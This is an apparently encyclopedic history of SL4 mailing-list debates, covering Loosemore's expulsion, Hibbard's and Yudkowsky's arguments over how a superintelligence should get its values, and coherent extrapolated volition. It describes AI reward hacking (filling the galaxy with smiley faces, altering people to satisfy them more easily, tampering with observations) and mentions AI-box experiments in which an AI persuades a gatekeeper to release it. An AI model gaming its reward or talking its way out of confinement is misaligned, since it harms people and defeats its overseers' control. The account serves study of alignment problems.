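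Yudkowsky was hasty in checking the authorities Loosemore had listed. He looked up two names, Oaksford and Philip Johnson-Laird, found no papers on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore had no idea the field existed. Johnson-Laird was a poor choice because Loosemore had named him as someone whose work he criticised. Loosemore had also listed Barbara Mellers, who had published experiments on the Linda problem with Hertwig and Kahneman in 2001.

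### Two accounts of the exclusion

On 26 August, the day after Yudkowsky's reply, Loosemore reposted his argument from May as the ninth part of a series (*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, 2006). He added a new heading but did not answer the evidence about wording or dice. Yudkowsky expelled him that month and soon after told the remaining subscribers to stop discussing the matter.

Loosemore said on LessWrong in 2012 that he had been raising technical objections to the institute's ideas about AI motivation since 2005, and that Yudkowsky had answered them with a long run of insults that ended with his expulsion. Shortly before he was expelled, he had offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could propose, and to accept the verdict. He believed that Yudkowsky had banned him to avoid this and had taken his words out of context to justify the ban. He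 thought the institute was like a cult that suppressed dissent.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the offence was dishonesty. They said Loosemore had claimed to be an experienced cognitive scientist who knew all about the conjunction fallacy, but that his messages showed he did not. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, also cited the old messages as an example of dishonesty when he argued with Loosemore on Facebook that April.

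The messages of May and August give this charge little support. In May, Loosemore called his reading of the Linda problem "quite likely". He admitted that his interpretation of the flood experiment would need testing and that he did not know whether anyone had tested it. He later claimed long acquaintance with the debate, which makes the admission surprising, but a person can discuss a subject for years without knowing a particular experiment. He also volunteered that he had forgotten the point of the dice problem and then got it wrong, which someone faking expertise would be unlikely to do. On 25 August Yudkowsky himself declined to say that Loosemore was "bluffing", and called him ignorant instead. The accusation of lying must rest on what Loosemore wrote after that, or on a harsher reading of what he had already written.

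The record also doesn't fully support Loosemore's claim that Yudkowsky suppressed dissent. The list had carried his objections for months, and Yudkowsky had answered some of them, if rudely. The quarrel that led to the ban was about psychology, although Loosemore had used it to attack the institute's approach to AI. Nothing in these messages shows that Yudkowsky wanted to silence that attack in particular, but they do show him losing patience with a critic he considered incompetent. He then acted as judge in his own dispute. In 1999 he had wanted bystanders to say which side was right, but this time he prevented that by closing the subject after the ban.

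Some readers on LessWrong thought it obnoxious of Loosemore to ask for an adjudicator in a scientific argument. Psychologists had already used one in a dispute over the same subject, the Linda problem. For the 2001 experiments, Kahneman and Hertwig agreed in advance on tests of their rival claims, and Mellers served as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed on some points afterwards.

Former subscribers disagreed about who had been right, but several disliked the ban. One thought Yudkowsky was basically right about the psychology but that the ban was disproportionate, because another member had spent years wilfully misunderstanding arguments based on Gödel's theorems without being banned. A second said that Loosemore was plainly not a troll and that Yudkowsky had called him one to avoid dealing with his arguments. A newcomer who read through the archive in 2012 concluded that Loosemore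 mostly knew his subject but was either somewhat dishonest or extremely imprecise.

### Decline and the proposal to close the list

The subscriber who defended Loosemore also recalled that traffic on SL4 fell for months after the ban, probably because people were disgusted, and that many moved to a new list started by Goertzel. Somebody replied that people often withdraw after a public row, whoever is at fault. SL4 was about to lose its main writer anyway, because Overcoming Bias opened that November and Yudkowsky did most of his public writing there for the next two years.

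By March 2011 the list was so quiet that Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and longtime subscriber, proposed closing it formally. Few people responded, and they disagreed. He then compared activity on several forums and found LessWrong about a thousand times as active as SL4. This settled nothing, and after a while he unsubscribed, reporting that only spam had arrived since his last message.

Some members responded to the proposal by recalling what they had valued, including Wei Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rolf Nelson's idea for deterring a hostile AI, which first appeared on SL4. They also mentioned Justin Corwin's reports on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out of confinement. One member thought there had been a lot of good discussion on the list before Overcoming Bias began.

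Gwern complained mainly about repetition on SL4, but also about too few links to earlier discussions and too little moderation. Yudkowsky had founded the list partly to get away from discussions that kept returning to basics, and banning Loosemore had not stopped the repetition. Another member had preferred to comment on Overcoming Bias because many of the people he wanted to reach would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list.

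Most people who discussed the closure cared more about preserving the archive than keeping the list open. Gwern doubted that Yudkowsky would keep paying at least eight dollars a year for the web address, and guessed that the site would disappear by 2030. Other members made copies or offered to host them.

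## Bill Hibbard against the Singularity Institute on what a superintelligence should value

Yudkowsky had been arguing with Bill Hibbard on the same list for three years by the summer he expelled Loosemore. Hibbard agreed with the Singularity Institute that people would eventually build superintelligent machines and that the wrong ones could be disastrous. He disagreed about what the machines should value, and he wanted voters and governments, rather than researchers, to decide.

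### A machine that loves everyone

Hibbard (2001) set out his proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and thought they would develop in the servers that connect people. Because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it, he predicted that one or a few enormous minds would be in intimate contact with everybody.

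Hibbard rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Rules are ambiguous and need judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to shape the machine's goals through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into more complex machines as the source of their rewards. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards.

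Hibbard foresaw some of the problems, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If two people score 8 and a third scores 2, the average rises from 6 to 8 when the third dies. He wanted the machine to care about each person, as a mother does about each of her children, and to have no values that served its own interests. He expected the public to reject a ban on intelligent machines, because people would want wealth without work, but to accept a law requiring the machines to love all humans. He compared such a law to safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

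### The layers of friendliness

The institute published its own design the same year in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described the features that would make an AI benevolent. The book is more about how a friendly goal system should be structured than what its goals should be (see the summary in the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*). The AI's top goal, or "supergoal", is friendliness, and it derives its other goals from that. The AI is also supposed to study how its programmers came to give it those goals and judge which parts of that process were valid.

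Yudkowsky defined Friendliness in terms of layers of the human mind. The AI would learn enough about most people to separate each mind into a "panhuman" layer that everyone shares, a "gaussian" layer of traits that vary along a bell curve, and a "personality" layer that belongs to the individual. It would then "converge to normative altruism" from the combined content of the panhuman and gaussian layers. Leaving out the personality layer was meant to keep the quirks of any one person, including the programmer, from deciding what the AI valued. Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to discover an objective morality, as he had in 1998, but he still left it much of the work of finding out what was good.

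### Four objections and the replies

Hibbard (2003) posted four objections on 9 May in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. The first was political. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and had relied on the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard answered that the most dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the corporations and governments that owned them, not the researchers, would choose the machines' values. These owners would choose profit or political and military power, and he argued that only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests.

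Yudkowsky replied within hours that there was "nothing to fight over". He thought the hard part was making an AI hold any chosen values at all. In his view, people who could do that would also know how to make it represent the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that they would want something as "small and mean" as profit or power. People who couldn't do it might destroy the world by accident, whatever they wanted. His point about accidents is a serious argument, but his point about capable people confuses skill with decency, since a team that could give an AI any values could give it selfish ones. His only support was that such people would find a way to cooperate because they would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each look after themselves do worse than if they had cooperated.

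Hibbard next complained that the institute's guidelines left their main terms undefined. Under them, the AI had to judge what was "valid", "good" or "mistaken" and what its programmers had intended, but there was no standard for these judgments, so a company could define the words to suit itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap and called his book "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knew how to perform. But he had not written the guidelines to constrain unwilling builders, and he thought nobody could force a builder who opposed friendliness to achieve it.

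Durant Schoon, another subscriber, defended the institute's approach. He argued that an AI that understood where its values came from could reconstruct them if something corrupted them, whereas an AI with values "carved in stone" could not. Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values, because an AI needs a standard to prefer one set of values to another, and somebody has to supply the first standard. This is a good objection to any design that leaves the AI to work out its own supergoal, but it is no reason to think that happiness is the right standard to supply.

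His third objection was about timing. Only a superintelligence could understand most of humanity well enough to apply the layered definition, so the AI would need some other set of values until it reached that level, and the book left those to "programmers". Yudkowsky answered that a young AI shouldn't be meddling in the real world, but that if it had to act, it might as well obey its programmer, perhaps with a veto of its own. He also agreed that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. Hibbard pointed out that an AI cut off from the world could not study the many people whose minds it was supposed to analyse.

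Hibbard also criticised the institute's Bayesian model of intelligence. He thought learning from experience was more fundamental and that reasoning had evolved to serve it, by helping a brain work out which of its past actions had led to a reward. Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard replied that he had never proposed non-Bayesian reasoning, and had meant that the institute was treating ordinary parts of intelligence as safety features. For example, he thought a rule requiring an AI to model the events that created it added nothing, because any sufficiently intelligent mind would do so anyway. He thought designers should make the AI's learning accurate and put all their safety effort into its values.

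### Could a democracy regulate it?

Goertzel suggested that the disagreement was mainly about how fast AI would improve, since regulation and outside review could help only if the improvement was gradual. Yudkowsky had already written that he was worried about AIs that "go FOOM", and that he might dismiss disputes about slower ones as ordinary politics. Hibbard answered on 26 May that the singularity would come years or decades after the first intelligent machines, because even a very fast learner would need a lot of experience to acquire good judgement.

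He saw three possible policies:

- Prohibition, which he thought technically impossible and politically unlikely, because AI would keep creating wealth and somebody would always build it illegally.
- No regulation, which he attributed to the institute and most SL4 members. He put the probability of unsafe AI under this policy close to 1, and expected frightened voters to reject it anyway.
- Regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives.

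Hibbard answered the objection that officials would not understand the designs by saying that the designers would have to convince them, as with other dangerous technologies. He argued that projects that evaded the law would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their computers and staff. He had a weaker answer for countries that didn't regulate, which he called a disturbing problem. He hoped that democracies would be richer, more numerous and better at cooperating by then.

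Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds, which he said no advocate of regulation had yet managed to do. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May. It required any device that learned and could perform at least 10^15 operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise that happiness in faces, voices and body language. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Powerful chips would detect when somebody had joined them into a large cluster, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Treaties and an international inspectorate would deal with military uses. A milder version allowed licensed private projects with inspectors inside their design teams.

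Hibbard said he had no experience with regulation, and he listed events that would make his plan fail, such as somebody reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. Yudkowsky criticized the value that the law would impose. He wrote that a drug could satisfy it, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the system would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people, and said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work, and that banning reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

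The tone worsened when they discussed voters. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map, and did not deserve Hibbard's trust. Yudkowsky thought that democracy gave people an illusion of infallibility and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. These arguments reminded Hibbard of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

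Yudkowsky's argument about the content of the rule was better than his argument about Congress. Hibbard's draft would have written one technical proposal, a fixed recogniser of happiness, into law. By 2004 he had replaced it with one that kept learning, so the law would have required a design he considered out of date. This counts against prescribing a value target too early, but not against inspections, licences or controls on chips, which do not depend on a particular target.

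### The smiley-face example

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared as a chapter in Bostrom's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft he quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure, and asked whether a superintelligence built as Hibbard proposed would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

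The problem starts with how the recogniser is trained. Trainers give it examples labelled as happy or not happy and correct it until its answers match the labels. They intend it to learn what happiness looks like in a person, but it could instead learn another rule that gives the same answers on those examples. Engineers then connect the recogniser to a powerful AI, which receives a reward whenever the recogniser reports happiness. If the recogniser accepts a microscopic smiley face, the AI can get far more reward by manufacturing smiley faces than by improving anyone's life.

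Yudkowsky illustrated this with two sets of data. The training set had three human smiles, marked as positive, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as negative. Later the AI met eighteen new items, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, and some galaxies and nanofactories. At least two rules fit the training set perfectly:

| Rule the recogniser might learn | Correct on the 15 training items | Counted as happy among the 18 new items |
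|---|---|---|
| A smiling human face | 15 | 2 human smiles |
| Anything shaped like a smile | 15 | 2 human smiles and 3 smiley faces |

Nothing in the new items shows which rule the trainers wanted. They could add smiley faces to the training set and mark them as negative, but that would prevent one mistake and leave others, such as the mannequins. The number of possible rules is enormous even for tiny pictures. A black-and-white picture of nine pixels can take 2^9 = 512 forms, and there are 2^512 ways to sort those forms into happy and unhappy. Each label eliminates half of the remaining ways, so after trainers have labelled 500 forms, 2^12 = 4,096 ways still fit every label. Real learning methods work only because they favour some rules over others, often simpler ones, but the rule they favour may not be the one the trainers had in mind.

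More training is also of limited help because a young AI cannot fill a galaxy with smiley faces, so people never get the chance to reject that outcome. Yudkowsky argued that once the AI could do it, correction would come too late, because a few horrified frowns would count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. He compared the failure to a well-known story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks and found that it had learned to detect cloudy days.

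On 5 June, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, that his recogniser would be better than people at reading emotion, and that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea Hibbard had since revised. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He said Yudkowsky's example assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. Hibbard called that a failure of intelligence and argued that a system that failed so badly would be no threat.

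Yudkowsky agreed that any superintelligence could tell the two apart, but asked whether it would put them in different categories when calculating its reward. He argued that a network the size of a planet, trained on the same tank photographs, could have learned to recognize the weather just as easily. Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do.

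Hibbard's charge of contradiction doesn't hold for the design in his own 2001 column. There, "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then hard-wire what those machines have learned into a more intelligent one. The more intelligent machine could therefore understand what a human is while its rewards still came from a crude recogniser. His 2004 revision is harder to dismiss, because it lets the recogniser keep learning and rewards it for agreement from people. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the AI could build molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!". The revision also rewards agreement from those whom the system currently recognises as human, so a mistake about who is human could help to confirm itself. A later dispute with Loosemore was about whether a superintelligence that understood what its makers meant would act on it.

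Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber, objected that an AI that wanted people to be happy could find the pleasure centres in their brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that he meant long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell answered that the AI could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard countered that most people would not regard someone whose pleasure centres were always on as satisfied with life, and that the AI would share their judgement.

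The two men also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had quoted Hibbard fairly. Hibbard asked for a stronger test case, in which the AI recognised emotions as well as any person, gave extra weight to unhappiness, and counted the dead as maximally unhappy so that it had no reason to kill anyone. Yudkowsky called such refinements "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He kept the 2001 passage because his editors wanted named examples, the later papers had no equally clear summary, and the column had appeared in what he called a peer-reviewed AI journal. That description was generous, since Hibbard began the column by explaining that it was about machine intelligence instead of visualisation.

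### What each man conceded

Yudkowsky offered to publish Hibbard's objections, and did. The notes in a reprint of the chapter direct readers to Hibbard's reply and mention the 2004 revision. In them, Yudkowsky also admits that the tank story may be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report of it, but maintains that such failures are a real concern when people build neural networks. In June 2006 he called *Creating Friendly AI* a legitimate example of what not to do, and said he could not think of a positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, apart from a standard result he had rederived. He had already replaced its definition of friendliness with collective volition in 2004, and Hibbard criticised that too.

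Hibbard repudiated hard-wired recognition during the same exchange and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 column. Hibbard (2012) conceded more in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledging that his AI would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily, and that his 2004 and 2008 papers had the same fault. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, although Powell had come very close to it in 2006 with his remark about satisfaction centres. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong and now called it moot. However, in both the smiley-face scenario and the failure he acknowledged, the AI finds an easier way to raise its reward than the one its designers intended.

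His replacement design appeared in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). It starts from a circular difficulty: a machine needs great intelligence to learn what people value, but it is unsafe until it has learned. Hibbard divided the work between two systems. One observes people and learns a model of the world, including what each person values, but takes no action except to report the model. Separate AIs of human-level ability talk to people on its behalf. The other system acts, and it chooses actions by how the modelled people would rate the futures they lead to. In simplified form, the value of a future is

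U(future) = (1/N) × Σ f(vᵢ(future))

Here N is the number of people alive when the second system starts, and vᵢ is the rating between 0 and 1 that person i, as they are now, would give that future. The function f rises more slowly at higher ratings, so the system gains more by helping people who are badly off. It gains nothing by altering people's values or creating new people who are easy to please, because only the present values of those N people count.

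Hibbard had also tackled a related failure, in which an AI tampers with its own observations to make the world look better than it is. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed defining value in terms of the AI's learned model of the world, so that falsified observations would not count as an improvement. Hibbard admitted that he could not prove the 2012 design avoids every unintended behaviour. Each modelled person judges a future by exploring a simulation of a short stretch of it, so a system that searches for the highest ratings might find a future that looks good only during that stretch. This resembles the smiley-face problem, with a simulated judge in place of the recogniser.

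The institute gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, listed the institute as one of his two affiliations and credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning about AIs that pursue simple instructions destructively. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that machines should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, saw the resemblance to his own largely forgotten paper as a form of vindication.

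Hibbard kept his political views. In 2012 he still thought military and economic competition was a greater danger than unintended behaviour, and in 2019 he suspected that one purpose of the many voluntary codes of AI ethics was to prevent mandatory standards. Yudkowsky has since come to favour government coercion too, though the treaty he wants is closer to the prohibition that Hibbard had ruled out as impossible.

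## Coherent extrapolated volition and the rival proposals

Yudkowsky replaced his layers of friendliness with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He first called it collective volition. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought that choosing a value target for a safe superintelligence was easier than designing any stable goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident.

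Yudkowsky also worried that people would argue about the target because it was fun, so he charged members of SL4 for speculating about what CEV would decide: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity. The money went to the Singularity Institute. Pointing out a problem with the theory remained free, but he decided what counted as a problem and promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation as criticism.

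### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky distinguished a person's volition from their decision. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision without helping him. His volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

For harder questions, the AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind and estimate how their choices would change under four conditions:

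- They knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They thought faster, and so found better ways to get what they wanted.
- They were more like the people they wished to be. Fred plans to murder Steve and claims that Steve is dangerous, but he actually hates Steve and wishes he were free of hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count it as part of his volition.
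- They had grown up further together, since people change one another's minds and someone extrapolated alone would develop unnaturally.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated choice is. "Muddle" is how much the choice contradicts itself, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the choice to the person as they are now.

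In June 2004 Michael Roy Ames, an SL4 subscriber, described collective volition as data that the AI would use to find out what people want. Yudkowsky replied that the AI should instead work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, and treat its own decisions as an approximation of that. He warned that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human wishes could alter people to make their wishes easier to satisfy. Hibbard acknowledged this fault in his own designs eight years later.

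### Whose wishes count, and what counts as agreement

The AI would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive at the time, about six billion people. Animals would have no vote, though the extrapolated population could decide to include chimpanzees. Yudkowsky rejected the alternative of giving each individual their own extrapolated wish. He argued that a collective procedure could later choose to become an individual one, but individuals with guaranteed control over their own affairs could never agree to change the arrangement. He also worried that the mind of a six-month-old baby might contain no wish to become a human adult.

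CEV takes into account how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a slight, muddled preference among 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. If a slight preference counts as 1, the minority wins by 70 to 60 when a strong preference counts as 7, but loses by 60 to 50 when it counts as 5. Yudkowsky gave no such weights, so his description does not determine how strong a minority's preference must be to prevail.

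Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they had.

Within two days of finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a description of a pleasant world. CEV was supposed to be only the starting procedure. The extrapolated population could use it to design a successor, which might be another AI, a constitution or something else. He now worried that rules requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove. He therefore made his rules about agreement optional features of the starting procedure, which weakened any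 assurance they offered to minorities.

### Three neighbours and a dam

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe live in a village that often floods, and disagree about a dam in the wild valley above it. Ana wants the dam because she thinks it will stop the floods. Ben says it costs too much, but he really opposes it because he hates Ana, and he wishes he could get over this. Chloe thinks the valley should stay wild even if people would gain from building there. None of them knows that the floods come from a stream that joins the river below the dam site, and that only a wall around the village would stop the flooding.

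| Neighbour | Present wish | Extrapolated wish about the floods | Extrapolated wish about the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Build the dam | Build a wall | Build houses |
| Ben | Don't build the dam | Build a wall | Unpredictable |
| Chloe | Don't build the dam | Build a wall | Leave it wild |

Extrapolation settles what to do about the floods, because all three would choose the wall, though nobody had asked for it. Ana and Chloe would still disagree about the valley, because they differ over what is valuable and neither has made a factual mistake. Ben might side with Ana if he first made peace with her, or with Chloe if he first spent a year walking in the valley. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave such questions open until people decided them, but waiting favors Chloe because the valley stays wild in the meantime.

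### Why not write a list?

Yudkowsky's main argument against giving an AI a short list of moral principles was that the list would leave things out. He illustrated this by treating human values as a sum:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible future and each term measures one thing that people care about. If programmers copy only the first ten terms, the AI will sacrifice any amount of the other 235 for a small gain in those ten. The robots in "With Folded Hands" make this kind of trade when they take away people's liberty to protect them from harm. Yudkowsky granted that human minds do not actually use such formulas. He also expected programmers to copy even the ten terms inaccurately, because moral statements make sense to people only against a background of shared emotions that an AI would lack.

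A list would also preserve its writers' moral mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out how recently Americans had forced black passengers to sit at the back of the bus, and asked which ordinary practices of his own time would horrify later generations. CEV was supposed to find such mistakes in advance by predicting what people would come to regret.

Yudkowsky argued for CEV's fairness by considering what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Neither side would accept the other's values. He thought each would want the other to look beyond its present beliefs and include everyone in the world, so he should follow the same advice. This gives conscientious opponents a reason to accept CEV, but it gives no reason to somebody who simply wants to rule the world, and Hibbard had already argued that the owners of the largest computers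 would want profit or power.

### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky developed the argument about omissions in his posts on Overcoming Bias. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals came, in reliable detail, from human morals. Human values have many parts, and he argued that losing just one of certain parts would be enough to ruin the future.

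Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all human values but not boredom. It would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feelings people enjoy but not their connection to anything real, so it would feel it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness, so nobody would enjoy them, although he was unsure whether such a mind was possible.

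Some readers replied that any capable agent would need something like boredom, since it has to explore to find better methods. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection with an example. An agent with a million hours to fill and 100 activities to choose from can try each for an hour, then repeat the best one for the remaining 999,900 hours. The agent explores efficiently but spends 99.99% of its time doing the same thing. A mind that had to keep solving new problems would explore for longer, and competition between many minds might reward that. The example therefore works best if one AI has enough power to stop developing and collect its reward, as Yudkowsky expected after a fast takeoff.

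He also answered the charge that it was narrow-minded to prefer human values. He had no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures. But he argued that the wish for a varied universe is itself a human value, and that an AI whose only goal is paperclips will not create such a universe. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and thought people might befriend aliens that had evolved only these three. On this view, a good future could differ from human life in many details.

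The fragility of value is a strong reason not to rely on a short list of values, but it is also a problem for CEV. If one missing value can ruin a future, then a moderate difference between two people's values might matter just as much once a superintelligence pursues one person's values to the limit. A universe that suits one person could seem worthless to the other. CEV therefore depends on people's values having enough in common after extrapolation.

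### Would the wishes converge?

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) pointed out that an AI can predict only a range of possible futures and that there may be no single collective wish that fits all of them. Because the laws of physics were unsettled, he found it hard to imagine the prediction converging, however powerful the AI.

Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that humanity might turn out to have no coherent extrapolated volition. In that case, he thought, the AI should fail visibly and safely rather than force an answer. But he was hopeful, partly because he thought many disagreements rest on factual errors that more knowledge would remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up, since Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone. This is an analogy rather than evidence. Two groups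 can hate the same third group, and people who love everyone can still disagree about what is good for people.

*My true rejection*, a LessWrong post explaining a refusal to donate to the institute, complains from personal experience that even one person can be hard to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's answer was that a population may be easier to predict than its members. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with a proposal without knowing how any one person would vote. Pollsters rely on this principle. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If the AI has the wrong idea of how people change as they learn, it will make the same mistake about everyone.

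*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another LessWrong post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a random pattern in a mathematical game will die out. If enough education would turn the hunter into the scientist, it is unclear why the scientist's wishes should count as the hunter's. Yudkowsky's measure of distance partly addressed this worry, since wishes the hunter could not understand would have little power to make things happen.

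LessWrong users also asked how an AI could tell which experiences make a person wiser. One adviser would send Fred to LessWrong, while another would send him to church. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from Fred's present idea of wisdom, improve Fred a little, and then ask the improved Fred what wisdom is. This avoids imposing an outside standard, but the result may depend on which improvement comes first, as it did with Ben and the valley.

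Programmers could try several methods of extrapolation until one produced agreement, but they might instead stop when they liked the answer. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. He calculated that a choice among three gives the programmers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He thought a team that needed sixteen attempts had failed to understand the problem.

### What would happen to minorities?

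Yudkowsky admitted that CEV could treat minorities terribly. If only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness, the other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, or might deny the 20% any further say. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance.

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky printed in the essay, found this very uncomfortable and suggested that people should at least have power over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that somebody has to tell the AI which rights are inalienable, and that a programmer who does so makes a decision that belongs to humanity. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the extrapolated population would adopt a bill of rights of its own.

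Yudkowsky's safeguard was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could approve or veto it, but not change it. This may be difficult to do well. Yudkowsky thought that even a good future would contain things that shock people today, much as interracial marriage would have shocked most abolitionists in 1800. The judge would have to distinguish moral progress from disaster, and might have only present-day prejudices to go by.

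Rovner's objection still has force because an extrapolation might contain mistakes, just as a short list of rights might, and a minority has more to lose if the extrapolation is wrong. Yudkowsky's reply depends on the belief that a flawed right would be harder to correct than a flawed majority.

### Hibbard's other objections

Hibbard considered CEV an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". His longest objection was political. If the institute's AI found no agreement and shut itself down, somebody else could still build a dangerous one. If the institute succeeded, he expected the American government to seize the project. Yudkowsky's only answer to this in his essay is the hope that a careful team would finish first.

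Hibbard also repeated that a young AI needs some values before it can work out everyone's volition. He pointed out that Yudkowsky mocked designs that relied on recognising smiles while expecting his own AI to respond when people screamed. Yudkowsky could reply that his AI would model what people would choose rather than treat the scream itself as the thing to avoid. That task differs from recognising expressions, but the reply would not explain how the AI would learn to identify a volition correctly.

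Hibbard thought CEV was close to his own plan, which combined everyone's happiness and gave extra weight to unhappiness. But he wanted the AI and humanity to keep influencing each other, and he understood Yudkowsky to want a "final" answer computed in advance. He partly misread CEV, which was only a starting procedure that people could replace.

His weakest objection was to the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goals would stay the same as the AI changed. He cited Gödel's theorem that any consistent mathematical system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but the theorem does not show that the institute's claim about an AI's goals is one of them.

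### Goertzel's aggregate and blend

Goertzel objected to extrapolation itself. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wanted to marry Susie. An AI discovers that Susie reminds Fred of his mother and that a more enlightened Fred would be disgusted by the match, so it concludes that marrying her is not part of his volition. Goertzel expected most people to distrust a being that overruled them in this way, and he thought that realising such things for himself was part of being Fred.

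Yudkowsky had an answer to this example. He had written that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and he wanted CEV to set a few general rules for the world rather than manage individual lives. One man's predicted regret would not be enough to make the AI act. But he had left these limits for the extrapolated population to choose, so Fred could not rely on them.

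Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, begins with what people want and believe now. He called a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs". The AI would search for a new gobs that was logically consistent, compact, supported by evidence and similar on average to those of the population. He thought programmers could already test the idea on simple software agents, but he expected that applying it to people would require brain scanning. A commenter, Tim Tyler, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before brain scanning did.

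Goertzel supported his approach with experiments on a reasoning program. When the program repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, it sometimes ended up with beliefs very different from the original ones, even though a more similar consistent set existed. He took this as a warning about improving people's minds in steps, though he acknowledged that the cases were not quite the same.

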